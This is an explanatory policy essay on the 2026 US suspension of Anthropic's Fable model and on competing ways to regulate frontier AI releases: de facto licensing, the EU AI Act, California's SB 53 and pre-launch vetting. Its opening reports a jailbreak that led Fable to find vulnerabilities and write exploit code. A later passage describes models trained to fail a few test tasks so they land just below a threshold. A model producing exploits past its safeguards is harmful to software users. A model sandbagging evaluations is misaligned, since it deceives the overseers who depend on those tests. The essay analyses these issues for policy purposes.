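The directive followed a report from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Sacks described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a White House official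 who called the directive "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that it had received only verbal evidence. The company later tested the exploit on other models, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

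Officials seem to have believed the report partly because it came from Amazon, which Sacks called a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. As an investor in Anthropic, Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in Fable, so its warning deserved attention. But Amazon's credibility couldn't show how much the flaw mattered. Officials' trust in the company had in effect overruled a formal procedure. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, that US government testers had helped examine Fable's safeguards before its release, but the officials who received the warning had not taken part in those evaluations.

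Bloomberg published the directive four days after Anthropic received it. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter to Anthropic cited a rule on military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but covered all foreign nationals and identified no military use. The article also casts doubt on whether a user who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, since the user never sees the model's code or its weights (the numbers that make it work). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found Commerce's authority at least plausible, because some dangerous answers might count as controlled technology.

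A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Export-control law exempts Commerce from ordinary judicial review, so challengers have to argue that it exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may not decide whether it did either.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could use them, and how hard they are to find. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping draft the scale. If it had existed in June, the two sides could at least have argued about a score.

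### Licensing without a licensing law

In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, meaning that companies need permission in practice though no law requires it. Conner argues this more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. The administration now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets early access, and tells the company when it may release the model to everyone. A company can in theory refuse, but OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Commerce shut down Anthropic's newest models.

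The complaint extends beyond the administration's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the order as involuntary preapproval.

The evidence that OpenAI felt threatened is circumstantial. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI also gave its own reason for a gradual release, which was that it was uncertain how people might use a much stronger model. But it had judged the model to be below its own critical threshold for hacking, and Altman called the limited launch "bad news". OpenAI wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The licensing argument therefore fits what happened in June well. Whether it fits later releases depends on the framework, which the public can't read.

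Just Security, another legal website, argued that courts would quickly block a permit system that Congress hadn't authorised. That safeguard is limited, because a court would have nothing to block if a company went along with an informal request.

In early August the White House announced that the framework was finished but wouldn't disclose what was in it or who had seen it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September it narrowed its request to the text, the terms that companies had received for a related programme, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for these arrangements. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, citing exemptions for classified information, information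 that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents. The framework itself is seven pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

### Why officials might want a free hand

Some of this secrecy can reasonably be defended, because new abilities can appear faster than officials can write rules. An ordinary US regulation takes months of drafting and public comment, while Commerce acted within three days of Fable's release. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks believed, months of delay could have been disastrous.

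Some evidence also has to stay classified. The NSA may know which software a foreign intelligence service is trying to break into, and a test based on that knowledge would reveal it to anyone who read the questions. Publishing a threshold also lets developers aim just below it. If a model counted as covered once it solved 60 of a test's 100 hacking tasks, a developer who knew the tasks could train its model to fail a few and score 59, while keeping the rest of its ability.

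These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but not to hide who decides, how long the decision may take, or what a company can do if it disagrees. A driving examiner can publish the pass mark and the appeals process without publishing the route. But the government says it can't separate out any part of the 60 pages for release.

Secrecy also makes favouritism impossible to rule out. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive. Sexton asks whether a similar call about GPT-5.5, which had comparable abilities, would have led to the same kind of order. The later limit on GPT-5.6 counts against simple favouritism, since it delayed OpenAI too. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order that cut off a product already in use. The difference could reflect timing, Anthropic's alleged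 refusal to cooperate, or a grudge, and outsiders can't tell which. Political appointees' new role in reviewing research grants creates the same problem.

### Brussels and Sacramento

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. A year later the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies to them either way.

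For the most capable models, a company that signs must write a safety framework and then a report on each model. The report covers the risks the company examined, the test results, the safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company normally has to bring in independent evaluators too, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. It sends the report to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release and doesn't have to wait for an answer.

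The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The public sees less than the regulator, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to manage the risk.

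California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does nearly the reverse. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and how much outsiders were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must describe and justify the removals. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days.

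California's SB 53 doesn't require any official to review a model before its release, or give anyone the power to block the release. The attorney general can sue afterwards, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU could fine a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue up to $900 million. SB 53 therefore relies mostly on public embarrassment and on whistleblowers, whom it protects. Both SB 53 and the EU's law let companies set many of their own thresholds.

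### A mandatory check before launch

Sexton's memo proposes that the United States go further than either law. Before each new frontier model came out, someone independent would have to decide whether it was safe to release, and developers couldn't release a model that failed. Decisions to block a model would have time limits, and defenders of critical infrastructure could get access first.

CAISI could do the vetting. Its budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. If it examined ten models a year and did nothing else, it could spend $1.5 million on each now, or $10 million with the larger budget. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent the June directive, so the White House could still interfere. Government reviews can also be slow. Sexton notes that the US drug regulator can take years to decide, while AI companies release new models every few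 months.

Congress could instead license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. They might be quicker and less exposed to politics, but the AI companies would pay them, so they might need reforms like those in Gujarat to stay honest. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model, so the final decision would still be political. The bill doesn't require anyone to approve a model before its release.

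Critics of vetting worry most about delay and about large companies using the rules to keep out smaller ones. AEI, a free-market think tank, prefers to let industry standards develop from experience and blames the EU's approach to technology for late products and lost investment. A deadline for government review would address the worry about delay. Under US merger law, for example, companies notify the government and wait 30 days, then may go ahead unless the government asks for more information or goes to court. But with CAISI's present budget, many models might be released without being examined because the deadline had passed.

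The memo also doesn't define how much risk is acceptable in a "safe" model, which is the hardest question. Even under a vetting law, someone would have to use judgment to answer it, but the law would make that person identifiable and could require written reasons.

### Quick to stop, slow to explain

Under case-by-case control, Commerce took three days to shut Fable down and another eighteen to let it back. A company planning a launch couldn't know whether to expect a delay or how long it might last. The European and Californian laws add no waiting period, so written rules don't have to be slower for a safe model. California has no way to halt a dangerous model, though, and the Commission would probably need weeks to gather documents and hear the company before ordering a withdrawal.

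Both written regimes, SB 53 and the AI Act, are much more legible than case-by-case rulings. SB 53 gives the public more to read, while a company has more material to use in an appeal under the AI Act. After the June directive, Anthropic had to guess at the government's reasoning from a letter and some conversations.

A government could act just as quickly without secrecy. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for remedies proportionate to the problem, which for Fable might have meant a deadline for blocking one technique. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. If such orders expired after 14 days unless officials published their reasons, Commerce would have had to do so by 26 June or let Fable return.
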